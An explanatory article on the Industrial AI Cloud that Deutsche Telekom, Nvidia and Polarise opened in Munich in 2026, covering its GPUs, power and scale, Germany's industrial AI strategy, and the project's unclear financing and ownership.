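# The Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia Industrial AI Cloud in Munich

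## What opened in Munich and the terms needed to follow it

The Industrial AI Cloud is a computing service that Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications group, runs from an underground data center in Munich and sells to companies, research institutes and public bodies. Telekom opened it on February 4, 2026, together with the American chip maker Nvidia and Polarise, a German data center company. The site is in the Tucherpark, a 1960s business district beside the English Garden, Munich's large central park. Telekom puts the investment at around €1 billion. Lars Klingbeil, Germany's finance minister and vice chancellor, came to the opening, as did Markus Söder, the minister-president of Bavaria, and Dieter Reiter, the mayor of Munich.

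Kühn wrote in Telekom's opening announcement, *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, that the service runs on nearly 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. That figure is for the finished center. heise online reported from the opening, in *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*, that customers had already rented the first servers but the four computer rooms were far from complete.

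By November 2026 the capacity had sold out, and Telekom announced that it would double the number of chips for just under €250 million, as Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft*. Telekom had also been preparing a bid for one of the EU's AI gigafactories, which are much larger centers, but had not yet decided whether to invest. Public money will go to seven gigafactory sites, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

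### GPUs, training and inference

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many small calculations at once. Engineers first developed it for computer graphics, where it can calculate each pixel's color independently. An ordinary processor (a CPU) has far fewer but more versatile cores, which suit work where each step depends on the one before.

Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produces a million results, each of which takes a thousand multiplications and about as many additions. No result depends on another, so a GPU can spread the work over thousands of arithmetic units and finish far sooner than a CPU would.

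The GPUs in Munich belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The B200 chips are for the heaviest AI work, while the RTX PRO cards also handle graphics and simulation. The figure of "nearly 10,000 GPUs" includes both types.

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how wrong the output is, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Inference happens after training. The parameters stay fixed, and the model computes an answer from an input such as a question or a sensor reading.

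As a rule of thumb, a language model that uses all its parameters every time does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment it reads or writes. With 100 billion parameters, roughly the size Kühn gives for the planned European language model Soofi, that is about 200 billion operations per fragment. Training takes about three times as many because the error must also be traced back through the model, and a training run for a large model covers trillions of fragments.

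Training and inference are different kinds of business for a data center operator. A training run occupies a large block of chips for weeks or months and then stops. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and demand for it varies with the time of day. Telekom wanted both. Soofi is a training job. In *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, Telekom's announcement of November 2025, Schindera also named Perplexity, an American AI search company that planned to run inference in Munich for users in Germany.

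### Renting computing power

A cloud is computing power that customers rent over a network instead of buying the machines. Renting suits short projects because the machines are expensive to buy. Dividing the €1 billion total by 10,000 chips gives about €100,000 per chip, including the building work, cooling, network and whatever else Telekom counts. At that rate, an engineering firm that wanted 200 chips for a six-week project would have to spend €20 million on equipment it had no use for afterward.

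In Munich, Polarise installs and operates the hardware, and T-Systems, Telekom's subsidiary for business IT, runs the cloud service on it. Kühn wrote that customers can book as much as they need, for anything from a pilot project to a production system that has to work all the time. T-Systems (2025) promised a quick start with no lead time in a sales flyer.

Renting moves the risk to the provider. A GPU loses value at about the same rate whether or not it is used, so the provider's income depends on utilization, the share of capacity in use. In sources on the Munich center, "utilization" often means the share that customers have booked, which can differ from the share in use because a customer can pay for a chip and leave it idle.

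Telekom's selling point over American companies that also rent out GPUs is digital sovereignty, which means roughly that a customer can control its data and IT without depending on a foreign power's consent. In *Quantum leap in German AI* (2026), the website deutschland.de reported Telekom's assurance that the data never leave Germany and that European employees administer them. It also asked how much independence that brings when the chips come from Nvidia.

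### Why megawatts

The industry usually states the size of a data center in megawatts, a unit of electrical power, because electricity limits how many chips it can run. An operator needs a grid connection large enough to power the chips and, because nearly all that power becomes heat, a cooling system large enough to remove it. Both are slow and expensive to enlarge. The chips are easier to replace, and a newer generation will usually do more calculations with the same electricity.

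heise online estimated the supply and cooling capacity of the Munich center at 15 to 20 megawatts in total. For 10,000 GPUs that works out at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, counting each chip's share of the cooling, the network and the other electronics. An electric kettle draws about as much, though only for a few minutes. If the center drew 20 megawatts around the clock, it would use about 175 million kilowatt-hours in a year, or what 50,000 households use at 3,500 kilowatt-hours each.

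Megawatts measure electrical power, although news reports sometimes use them to describe computing power. In November 2026, a dpa report published by Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Künstliche Intelligenz* described the center's "computing power" as rising to 20 megawatts. The figure refers to the expansion's electrical power. How many calculations the center performs with that power depends on which chips it uses and how busy they are.

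### Industrial AI

Industrial AI is AI used to design, simulate, make and maintain physical products. A model that predicts when a manufacturer's pumps will fail would count, but a chatbot that answers the manufacturer's mail would not. Katherina Reiche, the federal economics minister, made a similar distinction at Telekom's press conference in November 2026. According to the dpa report, she said that the first wave of AI had changed how people process information and that the next would change how they produce things.

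One of Schindera's examples is a factory that has not been built yet. Developers use Omniverse, Nvidia's 3D simulation software, to build a digital twin of it, a computer model that they keep consistent with the real plant or the plans for it. Suppose the robots on a planned assembly line keep standing idle because one conveyor brings parts too slowly. The planners can see the delay in the model, move the conveyor or add another, and run the same shift again before construction begins. A robot's control program can also learn to grip a part by practicing many thousands of times in simulation, where mistakes do no damage, before it moves a real arm.

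Some of this is simulation rather than AI in the strict sense. Engineers were simulating crashes and airflow long before neural networks became useful for it, and they now run many of those simulations on GPUs because the calculations can easily be split into parts that run at the same time. Kühn lists simulation software from Siemens, the German industrial group, among the offers on the Industrial AI Cloud. A customer may therefore use a lot of GPU time but little machine learning.

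### Two meanings of "AI factory"

Telekom calls the Munich center an "AI factory". The term has a commercial meaning and an official European one, and the center fits only the commercial one.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, uses the term "AI factory" as a comparison with manufacturing. In *Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom Unveil €1B AI Factory in Munich*, eWEEK quoted him comparing "factories of intelligence" to Germany's car factories. Deutsche Telekom's *Media kit Industrial AI Cloud* defines the term more soberly as "a highly specialized data center", and Polarise (2025) used nearly the same words. No law or public body decides who may use the term in this sense.

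An AI Factory in the official sense is a center selected by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), a set of slides from January, defines AI Factories as "dynamic ecosystems" around a supercomputer suited to AI, with data, training courses and support for companies and researchers. The slides list all 19 selected sites. The two in Germany are JAIF in Jülich and HammerHAI in Stuttgart. Telekom's center is not on the list.

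The two projects are also funded differently. In a press release, EuroHPC JU (2026) put the budget for HammerHAI's new supercomputer at €55 million, half from EuroHPC and half from the German federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg. Eligible European users will get free access, while Munich's customers pay. *For a sovereign Germany*, by Schindera, quotes Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, who called the Munich project "not a government measure, but a purely private-sector initiative" when Telekom and Nvidia presented it in November 2025. A year later Söder praised it as an investment without state money, according to dpa. Sewing and Söder were both promoting the project, but EuroHPC's list also supports their account. Public institutions can still be customers, and Leibniz University Hannover awarded Telekom the contract to supply the computing for Soofi.

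The double meaning of "AI factory" makes some of the publicity hard to interpret. In Telekom's photo captions from the opening, Klingbeil, Söder and Reiter connect "Germany's first AI factory" to the grid. In the official sense, the first was HammerHAI, which EuroHPC selected in December 2024 and which opened in April 2025, ten months before Munich. Kühn's headline uses the narrower phrase "first AI factory for industry". That is also debatable, because HammerHAI focuses on industry, manufacturing and engineering, although it was still using its partners' existing computers when Telekom's site opened.

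### How large the center is

In its release on the opening, *Gigantische KI-Fabrik eröffnet in München* (2026), the Bavarian state government ranked the center among the largest of its kind in Europe. heise online ranked it among the smaller AI data centers then planned in Germany. Both rankings can be correct, because a center can be large compared with those already running and small compared with those still planned.

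Telekom also said that the center would raise Germany's AI computing power by about 50 percent. heise online stated the claim more carefully, comparing the center with the AI computing that customers could book in Germany at the time. That comparison probably excludes public research machines, where users apply for time instead of buying it.

Munich is small next to American projects in both GPUs and cost. eWEEK compared its 10,000 GPUs with the roughly 450,000 planned, as of 2025, for the Texas site of Stargate, the data center program led by OpenAI. Texas would have 45 times as many, or about 22 times as many once Telekom has doubled the number in Munich. Google plans a $17 billion data center campus in Georgia, according to a December 3, 2026 headline that the German web magazine Dr. Web displayed beside Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026). That is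 more than ten times the cost of both Munich stages together.

EuroHPC JU describes JUPITER, the supercomputer in Jülich, as Europe's first exascale supercomputer, which means that it can do at least a billion billion operations per second, or one exaFLOPS. Telekom gives "up to 0.5 ExaFLOPS" for Munich. A chip does many more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long, exact ones. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, while AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Telekom did not state the format behind its figure, so the two figures do not establish that Munich has half the power of JUPITER.

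Such figures can vary widely, as with HammerHAI, from which EuroHPC JU expects more than 15 exaFLOPS of peak inference performance. Taken at face value, that is thirty times the power of the Munich center for about one eighteenth of the money, which is not credible.

Comparing chip counts is cruder but less likely to mislead. In January 2026 EuroHPC JU reported a combined total of 27,104 Nvidia GH200 chips for JUPITER and two smaller machines, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden. JUPITER is the only one of the three in the exascale class and has most of the chips. Munich's first stage, with nearly 10,000, is therefore clearly smaller, though its chips are a generation newer. The doubling would bring it to nearly 20,000, much closer to JUPITER but still short of the roughly 25,000 that EuroHPC JU expects in each of its largest AI Factories.

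## Why Germany turned to AI for industry

The German government does not expect to match the American projects. "We probably won't win the race when it comes to large language models," the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, said in August 2026, according to *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026). She thought Germany had a much better chance in industrial AI.

The argument for focusing on industry is that American and Chinese companies are far ahead in general-purpose AI models and the computing power to train them, but German manufacturers own valuable data about complicated production processes and employ people who understand those processes. By this reasoning, the market for AI in production is still open, and Germany needs its own computing power so that its companies can turn this knowledge into products before others do.

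Telekom only needs customers who pay for GPUs, so it can make money in Munich even if parts of the argument are wrong. Political support for the center depends much more on the argument.

### Manufacturing under pressure

German manufacturers were in trouble when the center opened. Their exports to China fell to €81.8 billion in 2025, the lowest in a decade, according to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026). These exports had dropped by nearly a quarter since their 2022 peak, and car deliveries had dropped by 66 percent. Chinese manufacturers were also competing hard in Germany's other main export markets.

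*Industrie 4.0* (2026), a survey by Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, covers 555 manufacturers with at least 100 employees. Sixty-two percent felt strong competitive pressure from rising Chinese exports. About 45 percent expected to cut jobs on a larger scale in the coming months, up from 34 percent a year earlier.

Christian Piechnick, head of the robotics software company Wandelbots, was blunter than the politicians when Telekom presented the Munich project in November 2025. "Made in Germany is no longer a quality criterion," he said, according to Schindera. He argued that German production had become too slow, too expensive and too inflexible, and that AI was the way to catch up quickly. Wandelbots is one of Telekom's partners in Munich, so Piechnick had a commercial reason to say so, though the export figures are consistent with his criticism.

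Germany's economics ministry projected that widespread use of AI in industry could add at least one percentage point to annual economic growth, starting in 2026, DW reported. That looks too high. Manufacturing makes up about a fifth of the German economy, so its output would have to grow about five percentage points faster every year to produce the whole gain by itself.

Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), supports the strategy but doubts that it can stop the decline of manufacturing in the long run. He told DW that industrial production would still play a big role over the next five to ten years but would not be the most important sector. He said Germany had to move slowly toward services, especially digital ones.

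### The American and Chinese lead

Few people in the German debate dispute that the US and China are ahead in AI. In *Der Deutschland Case* (2026), the internet industry association eco wrote that companies from those two countries have the most influence on large base models, and argued that Germany should use AI to renew its industrial strengths.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the Bundestag in April 2026 that China and the US operate "in entirely different dimensions". The speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger, zur Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), gives no figures for either country. Wildberger said Germany has more than 2,000 data centers, which have a combined capacity of about three gigawatts and use about four percent of the country's electricity. He called Germany the largest data center location in Europe.

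Most of these data centers do ordinary computing such as web hosting and company software, so the three gigawatts are a poor measure of AI capacity. Telekom's publicity claims that nearly 10,000 GPUs raised Germany's AI computing power by about 50 percent, which would mean the country previously had the equivalent of about 20,000 such chips and has about 30,000 with Munich. The Stargate site in Texas was to get 450,000, fifteen times as many. Adding the JUPITER supercomputer, which Telekom's comparison probably leaves out, would bring the German total to somewhat over 50,000, still only about an eighth of the Texas figure. This estimate is crude because it treats all chips as equal and misses any that companies keep for themselves, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

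### What factory data is worth

Chancellor Friedrich Merz has made data the center of his case. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said Germany had one of the world's largest pools of industrial data, DW reported. In October he told an investment summit in Berlin that this was an "enormous advantage" and that German industry was determined to use the data itself, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Merz preist Industriedaten als "enormen Vorteil" für KI-Aufbau in Deutschland an*. Reiche spoke of a "real competitive advantage".

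Developers trained large language models mostly on text and images, much of it from the public internet. Industrial data, such as the vibration readings of a grinding machine or the settings at which a press produces cracked parts, is valuable because it is not available there. Manufacturers keep it on their own computers, and an American AI company cannot collect it without their permission. Krüger told DW that Germany could build smaller, specialized models from more than a decade of data held by the Mittelstand, the country's small and medium-sized companies.

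The advantage is much less clear against China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector and therefore a great deal of factory data too. Merz and Reiche could still be right that German data is better for some purposes, for instance because it covers unusually complex machines, but neither gave evidence for that in these remarks.

A company may also have data that a model can't learn from. Suppose it wants to predict when its pumps will fail. It has ten years of pressure and temperature readings, but the maintenance staff recorded repairs on paper, the clocks in two of its plants are several minutes apart, and the pumps failed only six times. Someone has to match the readings to the repairs by hand, and even then the model has only six failures to learn from. Well-run factories have even fewer examples because their machines rarely break.

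Manufacturers report problems of this kind. In Bitkom's *Mangelnde IT-Infrastruktur und Daten bremsen Einsatz digitaler Zwillinge* (2026), which draws on the same survey of 555 companies, 57 percent said that the data needed for digital twins was missing, and 48 percent said that digital twin projects often fail because of poor IT infrastructure. These are opinions about industry in general, and Bitkom did not inspect any company's data. Sixty percent called their own company a latecomer to digital twins, and another 14 percent thought it had already missed its chance.

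The "pool" of data Merz described actually belongs to thousands of separate companies, many of them competitors. Krüger said Germany would stay competitive if it could build infrastructure "trustworthy enough for companies to hand over their data". Bitkom's vice president, Tanja Rückert, likewise urged companies to be open to sharing. If most companies keep their data to themselves, a mid-sized company may have too little to train anything useful.

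### How many companies use AI

Estimates of how many German companies use AI differ widely. The Federal Statistical Office's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37 percent of companies with at least ten employees use it, up from 26 percent in 2025. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) puts the share at 57 percent. Zimmermann's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (2026), from the state development bank KfW, reports only 20 percent among small and medium-sized companies. Company size probably explains part of the difference, because large companies use AI more and the Mittelstand includes many tiny ones.

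Most of this use has little to do with production. In KfW's data, the most common applications are generating language (14 percent of companies) and recognizing text (10 percent). The Federal Employment Agency's Institute for Employment Research found a similar pattern for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The share of German workplaces using it rose from 5 percent in 2023 to almost 25 percent in 2025, but most of them use freely available tools and only a small share train models on their own data (IAB 2026). A machine builder whose sales staff draft emails with a chatbot counts as an AI user in such statistics.

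Bitkom's manufacturing survey is the most useful source on AI in production, and its trend is unfavorable to the strategy. In early 2026, 40 percent of manufacturers used AI in production and 38 percent planned to. A year earlier, Bitkom (2025) had reported 42 percent and 35 percent. With about 550 companies in each survey, the two-point drop in use can easily be chance. But there is no sign of growth either, in a period when the Federal Statistical Office recorded an eleven-point rise in AI use across the economy.

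The organizers of the Hannover Messe, Germany's main industrial trade fair, cite a higher figure in *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), from a survey by the American network equipment maker Cisco. It found that nearly two thirds of German industrial companies already use AI in running production, which would put the country at the front in Europe. Cisco surveyed only about 100 people in Germany, but even the resulting margin of error of nine or ten points either way is too small to explain the gap with Bitkom's 40 percent. Cisco polled executives and may have reached larger companies or ones keener on AI. Bitkom's sample is more than five times as large and representative of manufacturers with 100 or more employees, so its figure deserves more weight.

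Physical AI, which lets machines or robots carry out physical tasks on their own, is rarer still. Only 6 percent of the manufacturers Bitkom surveyed use it, though 28 percent plan to. Reiche promoted physical AI at the government's digital summit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026).

In the 2026 survey, 55 percent of companies agreed that German industry was at risk of missing the AI revolution, up nine percentage points from the year before. Yet 51 percent placed their own company among the pioneers or at the very top in AI for production.

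### Whether the market is still open

The low numbers can also support the government's case, because if few factories anywhere run on AI, no supplier can already dominate the market. Germany also has serious contenders. Siemens sells automation equipment to factories around the world and is adding AI assistants to it. Bosch is spending €2.4 billion on AI for quality control in manufacturing, according to DW. When Telekom presented the Munich project, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said his company would use the center for its own work and to provide software to customers.

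However, only 10 percent of the manufacturers in Bitkom's survey said Germany currently leads in Industry 4.0, the German term for digitally networked production. China was named by 34 percent and the US by 21 percent, while South Korea was just behind Germany. Most of the robots on show at the Hannover Messe in April 2026 were Chinese, according to Forrester's *Hannover Meße 2026* (2026). Trade fair exhibits don't measure sales, but Chinese robot makers clearly think they can sell to German factories.

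American companies are already part of the German projects. Siemens is developing what it calls an Industrial AI Operating System with Nvidia, and the Munich center's software includes Nvidia's Omniverse. A German success in industrial AI could therefore earn American suppliers a good deal of money.

General-purpose models may be a bigger threat to the strategy than any rival maker of factory software. They have already taken over work such as translation, which once needed specialized systems. A general model can read a machine's manual, write control code for it, and look for the fault in an uploaded sensor log. If it does these tasks well enough, a manufacturer has no reason to train its own model and can instead rent one from an American provider, supplying its data with each question. The adoption figures are consistent with this, since German companies have mostly started with general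 tools.

There are reasons to think specialized models will survive. A controller that has to correct a robot's arm within milliseconds cannot wait for an answer from a distant data center, and a wrong answer can stop a production line or injure someone. Small models can run on a computer next to the machine, and engineers can test them thoroughly for their one task. A company's data also keeps some value whichever kind of model becomes standard, since even a general model gives better advice about a machine when it has that machine's history.

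Ishansh Gupta, who leads AI and digitalization work at BMW, described to DW a tool that would do more than find patterns in data. Managers could ask how a strike in Poland would affect their supply chain, then compare the effects of changing suppliers or moving production. DW wrote that models with such insight into causes could be up to five years away. Germany's head start in industrial AI may be smallest for this kind of tool, because it requires broad reasoning about a changing world, which the developers of general models are working on.

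### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Reiche made the case for more computing power in Munich on November 9, 2026, when Telekom announced the center's expansion. "Computing power is the location factor of our time," she said, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung. A location factor is anything that makes a place attractive to business, such as cheap energy or skilled workers. She expects the next wave of AI to change production, so she argued that Germany had to combine AI with its decades of industrial knowledge to stay competitive. Tim Höttges, Telekom's chief executive, said Germany must create value from AI itself and not merely use it.

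Wildberger had called computing power the new raw material and data centers the refineries in a Bundestag speech. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, described data centers in similar terms when Telekom and Nvidia presented their plans in November 2025. According to Bitkom (2025), one in four companies already used cloud AI services, and almost one in two would do so within five years.

In *Nutzung und Verwendung von KI*, Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) studied workplaces in Baden-Württemberg, home to many carmakers and machine builders. The reasons workplaces gave for not using AI included a lack of knowledge, a poor fit with how their business works, legal uncertainty, and worries about data protection and security. More GPUs would not help with the first two. A data center under German control might ease the worries about data, so Telekom's promise of sovereignty could matter more to these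 workplaces than the number of chips.

Bain's *Hannover Messe 2026* (2026) argues that many manufacturers that do use AI remain stuck in pilot projects because of how they are organized, and that technology is no longer the constraint. Bain is a management consultancy that earns money from reorganizing companies, but Gupta described a related problem from inside BMW. Gupta told DW that German firms often try to perfect their AI products before releasing them, while American and Chinese firms release imperfect versions and improve them with user feedback.

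Krüger's preference for small models raises another difficulty, because small models need very little computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of training data, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion fragments needs 120 billion billion operations. A GPU that sustains a million billion operations per second, a plausible rate for a Blackwell chip in training, would finish in about a day and a half. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments would take the same chip about 190 years. A manufacturer that needs only the small model could train it over a weekend on almost any rented GPU in Europe.

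Other work requires thousands of chips. Siemens's customers want to run large simulations, and the Munich company Agile Robots is training a general model for robots, which its chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, said demands "immense computing power". Large language models need it too. The Munich center sold out within nine months, which is the best evidence that some German customers were short of computing power. But a few large customers can fill 10,000 GPUs, so the sellout is little evidence of a similar shortage among the thousands of smaller manufacturers that politicians cite when they defend the strategy. The surveys suggest that most of these manufacturers instead lack usable data and people who know what to do with it.

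### The policies and the money

The government's main program is the High-Tech Agenda, which Merz launched in 2025. It includes €18 billion in promised funding before 2029 and covers six fields: AI, quantum computing, microelectronics, biotechnology, nuclear fusion and climate-neutral mobility. Research minister Dorothee Bär welcomed the Munich center as fitting the spirit of the agenda, although Telekom built it without money from the program.

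The cabinet adopted Germany's first national data center strategy, which the Bundestag debated in April 2026. The government wants to at least double capacity by 2030, to more than six gigawatts, and to quadruple computing power for AI. The extra three gigawatts would equal 150 data centers the size of the one in Munich, if each draws 20 megawatts.

Several of the strategy's 28 measures deal with electricity and land. Many applicants are waiting for a grid connection, including speculators with no real plan to build. The government intends to give speculative applications lower priority so that serious builders get power sooner. It also wants to relax the rules on using waste heat where no homes are close enough to take it. Towns that accept a data center are to receive a share of the business tax it pays.

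The tax share is meant to win over local people. In Munich, Reiche returned to the problem of gaining their support. Protests against data centers' use of electricity and water had become a major issue in the American midterm elections, held a few days earlier, and many towns had restricted construction. Reiche warned against letting legitimate concerns turn into blanket opposition in Germany.

In July 2026 Reiche also set a new focus on AI for the Industry 4.0 platform, an existing network of companies, researchers and associations. The website deutschland.de reported in *Reiche* (2026) that the aim is to establish AI across all of industry by 2030. The new steering group includes representatives of 17 industrial companies, among them Siemens, Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and the machine builder Trumpf. The 2030 target is ambitious because only 40 percent of larger manufacturers use AI in production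 today, and that share did not rise in the past year.

Business leaders have their own initiative, Made for Germany, with more than 100 member companies. It aims to make the country more attractive to business and speed up digitalization. Schindera listed the Industrial AI Cloud as one of the initiative's first flagship projects.

Politicians have also tried to present regulation as an advantage. The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems based on how risky their use is, and companies have often criticized it as a burden. DW described a German strategy of selling "trustworthy AI", in which clear rules help manufacturers offer safe and reliable systems. Reiche likewise called the Act a good foundation for industrial AI. The legal uncertainty that companies reported in Baden-Württemberg suggests that many do not yet find the rules clear. An EU strategy for industrial AI was still a draft at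 the end of November 2026, when Bitkom (2026) welcomed it and asked for concrete steps to carry it out.

All this is modest beside American spending. The High-Tech Agenda's €18 billion, spread over six technologies and several years, is about $21 billion at the exchange rate DW used in February. Google plans to spend $17 billion on one campus in Georgia. Comparing public money with private investment favors the US, but including private German projects does not narrow the gap much. Wildberger mentioned one German company that is investing €11 billion in data centers in Brandenburg. Together with Bosch's €2.4 billion and both stages of the Munich center, that is nearly €15 billion, about the same as Google's campus.

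Krüger argues that industrial AI gives Germany a chance to catch up without taking risks on the American or Chinese scale. This is reasonable for the small, specialized models he has in mind, but less convincing for robot models and large simulations, where German companies will compete for the same chips as everyone else.

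## The agreement of 2025 and who owns, runs and supplies what

Nvidia announced the project in Paris on June 11, 2025, four months before Polarise leased the building in Munich. NVIDIA (2025) described it as the world's first industrial AI cloud for European manufacturers, with 10,000 GPUs at an unspecified site in Germany. Nvidia called the project an investment but did not give an amount or mention Telekom.

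Telekom presented itself as the partner the same month. Langkamp wrote in *AI Turbo for Gigafactories* that Telekom would be responsible for data centers, operations, sales and security, and Nvidia would provide the chips and hardware. Neither company explained why Nvidia chose Telekom, but Telekom was an obvious candidate because it had its own data centers, a sales force that dealt with large companies, and plans to bid for an EU gigafactory.

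The plans had been under way since Pentecost, June 8, 2025, according to heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich*, and Nvidia made them public within days. The center opened almost eight months later, so Telekom's slogan "from idea to launch in six months" slightly understates the time. Ferri Abolhassan, the chief executive of T-Systems, counted from the start of the renovation instead (Abolhassan, in *Europe's most modern AI factory*).

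The choice of site may still have been open in August, when Tim Höttges, Telekom's chief executive, told analysts that the chips would go into existing data centers and mentioned two operators in which Telekom had invested, Mindcubes and Greenscale. The chips went into a building that Telekom does not own, the former data center of HypoVereinsbank, a Munich bank. Polarise signed a 13-year lease for it in October, as the owners reported in Commerz Real's *Bavaria’s first AI factory opens in Tucherpark* (2026).

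Höttges and Jensen Huang presented the project on November 4, 2025, in a former gasometer in Berlin. The federal ministers for digital affairs and research also spoke, as did the heads of the German software company SAP and several future users. According to heise online, Höttges said that Telekom was "testing the waters" to see whether it could compete in the market for AI data centers. Polarise was already converting the building in Munich, but Telekom left the company out of its main press release and mentioned it only in a longer announcement with technical details. Polarise published its own release two days later.

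### Who does what in Munich

Commerz Real, a German asset manager, and Hines, an international property investor, own the building. They lease it to Polarise and have no announced role in the computing. The lease runs for thirteen years, which is long for this business. If a generation of GPUs stays competitive for about five years, Polarise will need customers for two or three generations of them during the lease.

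Polarise designed the specialized infrastructure, including the power supply, "up to the rack", the cabinet that holds the servers. Polarise (2025) wrote that Telekom would put the chips into operation. Other accounts describe a broader role, installing and operating all the hardware, and the two companies may share the work on the servers.

Commerz Real calls T-Systems, which runs and sells the cloud service, the "anchor user" of the first stage. In the property business, this means the main customer that makes a project viable. The term does not rule out other users, so Polarise could rent part of the building's capacity to companies unconnected to Telekom.

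Abolhassan listed three ways to buy the service. Customers can rent GPUs alone, rent them with pretrained AI models, or also pay T-Systems to manage the whole system. The first option suits a company with its own AI specialists, while a machine builder without any would probably need the third.

Besides Omniverse, Nvidia supplies CUDA-X, a collection of ready-made routines that programs use to run calculations on its GPUs, and AI Enterprise, a package for developing and running AI models.

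SAP supplies the Business Technology Platform, which companies use to build applications and connect them to the data in their SAP systems, such as orders and stock levels. According to Schindera, SAP and Telekom are aiming this offer at public institutions and security agencies. It could also bring in industrial customers, because many already run their accounts and supply chains on SAP. A customer that rents only GPUs presumably doesn't need the platform.

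An engineering firm that rents 200 GPUs for six weeks would pay T-Systems, which would pay Polarise for space, power and cooling. Polarise would pay rent to Commerz Real and Hines and interest to its lender. This is the likely flow of money, but the companies have not published the contracts. It also isn't clear from their announcements whether any of the firm's payment reaches Nvidia.

### What the €1 billion includes

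Telekom called the project "a one-billion-euro partnership" without saying who pays which part. T-Systems' *We are building Europe's most modern AI factory* says that T-Systems and Telekom were investing the money "together with NVIDIA". *ITC Giants Pair to Build Massive Sovereign German Data Center*, by the federal government's trade and investment agency, Germany Trade & Invest, uses similar words. It also says that construction would start in early 2026, although Polarise was already building by then, so the agency probably had no independent knowledge of the finances.

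Part of the financing is public. In January 2026, Macquarie (2026), an Australian financial group, announced that it would provide Polarise with up to €117 million for the Munich data center and other projects in Germany and Europe. Most of the money was for Munich, according to TelcoTitans' *Macquarie backs DT data centre partner Polarise*.

Macquarie's *Supporting the buildout of an AI-sovereign Europe* describes the money as senior debt, a loan that the borrower has to repay before its other debts. Macquarie went from outline terms to paying out money in three weeks. The loan covers the fit-out, and Macquarie wrote that buying GPUs was "planned for later stages", so Polarise probably did not use it to buy the first chips in Munich. Neither Polarise nor Telekom said whether the loan counts toward the €1 billion.

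The expansion announced in November 2026 is priced at just under €250 million, or about €25,000 per additional chip, a quarter of the figure for the first stage. Telekom and its partners had to pay for some things only once, mainly the conversion of the building, but the Macquarie loan suggests that the conversion cost around €100 million. If the first 10,000 chips cost about as much as the second 10,000, this rough comparison leaves more than €600 million unexplained.

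The first chips may have been more expensive models, or the €1 billion may include years of rent, electricity and staff. Telekom may also have counted Nvidia's contribution at list price, and the €250 million may be only Telekom's share of the expansion. Whatever the reason, the €1 billion is a poor guide to what Telekom itself spent.

### Whether Nvidia invests or only sells

James Ratzer, an analyst at New Street Research, asked on Telekom's earnings call in August 2025 how much Telekom would invest and whether the deal would stay off its balance sheet. According to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), Höttges answered that Telekom would invest in data center infrastructure, while Nvidia was providing the 10,000 graphics cards. "This is an investment coming from their angle," he said. He gave no amounts. He said a gigafactory would most likely be off the balance sheet, but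 did not say whether the first 10,000 chips would be.

Taken literally, this means that Nvidia contributed the chips. Huang's remarks in Berlin also fit a joint investment. He said that €1 billion was not a huge sum for companies the size of Nvidia and Telekom, and that Nvidia was ready to invest more in Germany. But T-Systems' *Industrial AI Cloud* (2025), a sales flyer from the same month, says that Telekom "is providing" the GPUs. A company can "provide" chips by selling them, leasing them or giving them away.

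Who owns the chips matters most if customers stay away. Suppose the chips are worth €250 million and half of them stand idle. If Telekom bought them, Nvidia has already been paid and Telekom bears the loss. If Nvidia still owns them and takes a share of the rental income, it loses money too. Between these two cases, Nvidia could sell the chips at a discount or accept later payment, and could reasonably call either an investment.

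LSEG's *Q4 2025 Deutsche Telekom AG Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript from February 2026, offers weak evidence that the chips are leased. Abolhassan told investors that T-Systems' operating profit would grow more slowly that year, partly because of investment in sovereign cloud and AI. Telekom calculates this profit before depreciation but after lease costs, so leasing chips would reduce it, while buying them would barely affect it. The slower growth could equally come from leasing a data center or hiring staff.

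Höttges's answer is the best evidence that Nvidia did more than sell its products, because he was replying to a direct question from an analyst. But he worded it loosely and gave it before Polarise had signed the lease, and the terms may have changed. In their announcements, Telekom and Nvidia did not disclose what share of the €1 billion each has, what the chips cost or who owns them. T-Systems and Polarise did not disclose how long their contract runs. If it is shorter than the lease, Polarise will have to find another large customer or keep paying rent on a half-empty building.

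### Polarise and its new investor

Polarise was founded only in 2024 and opened its first comparable center, in Oslo, in 2025, the year it signed the Munich lease. The 15 years of experience it advertises must therefore come from earlier projects by its staff or partners. The company also plans sites in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia. One is a former shortwave transmitter site west of Munich, which Polarise had not finished buying by November 2026 and where it faced a petition against the project, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry *Polarise*.

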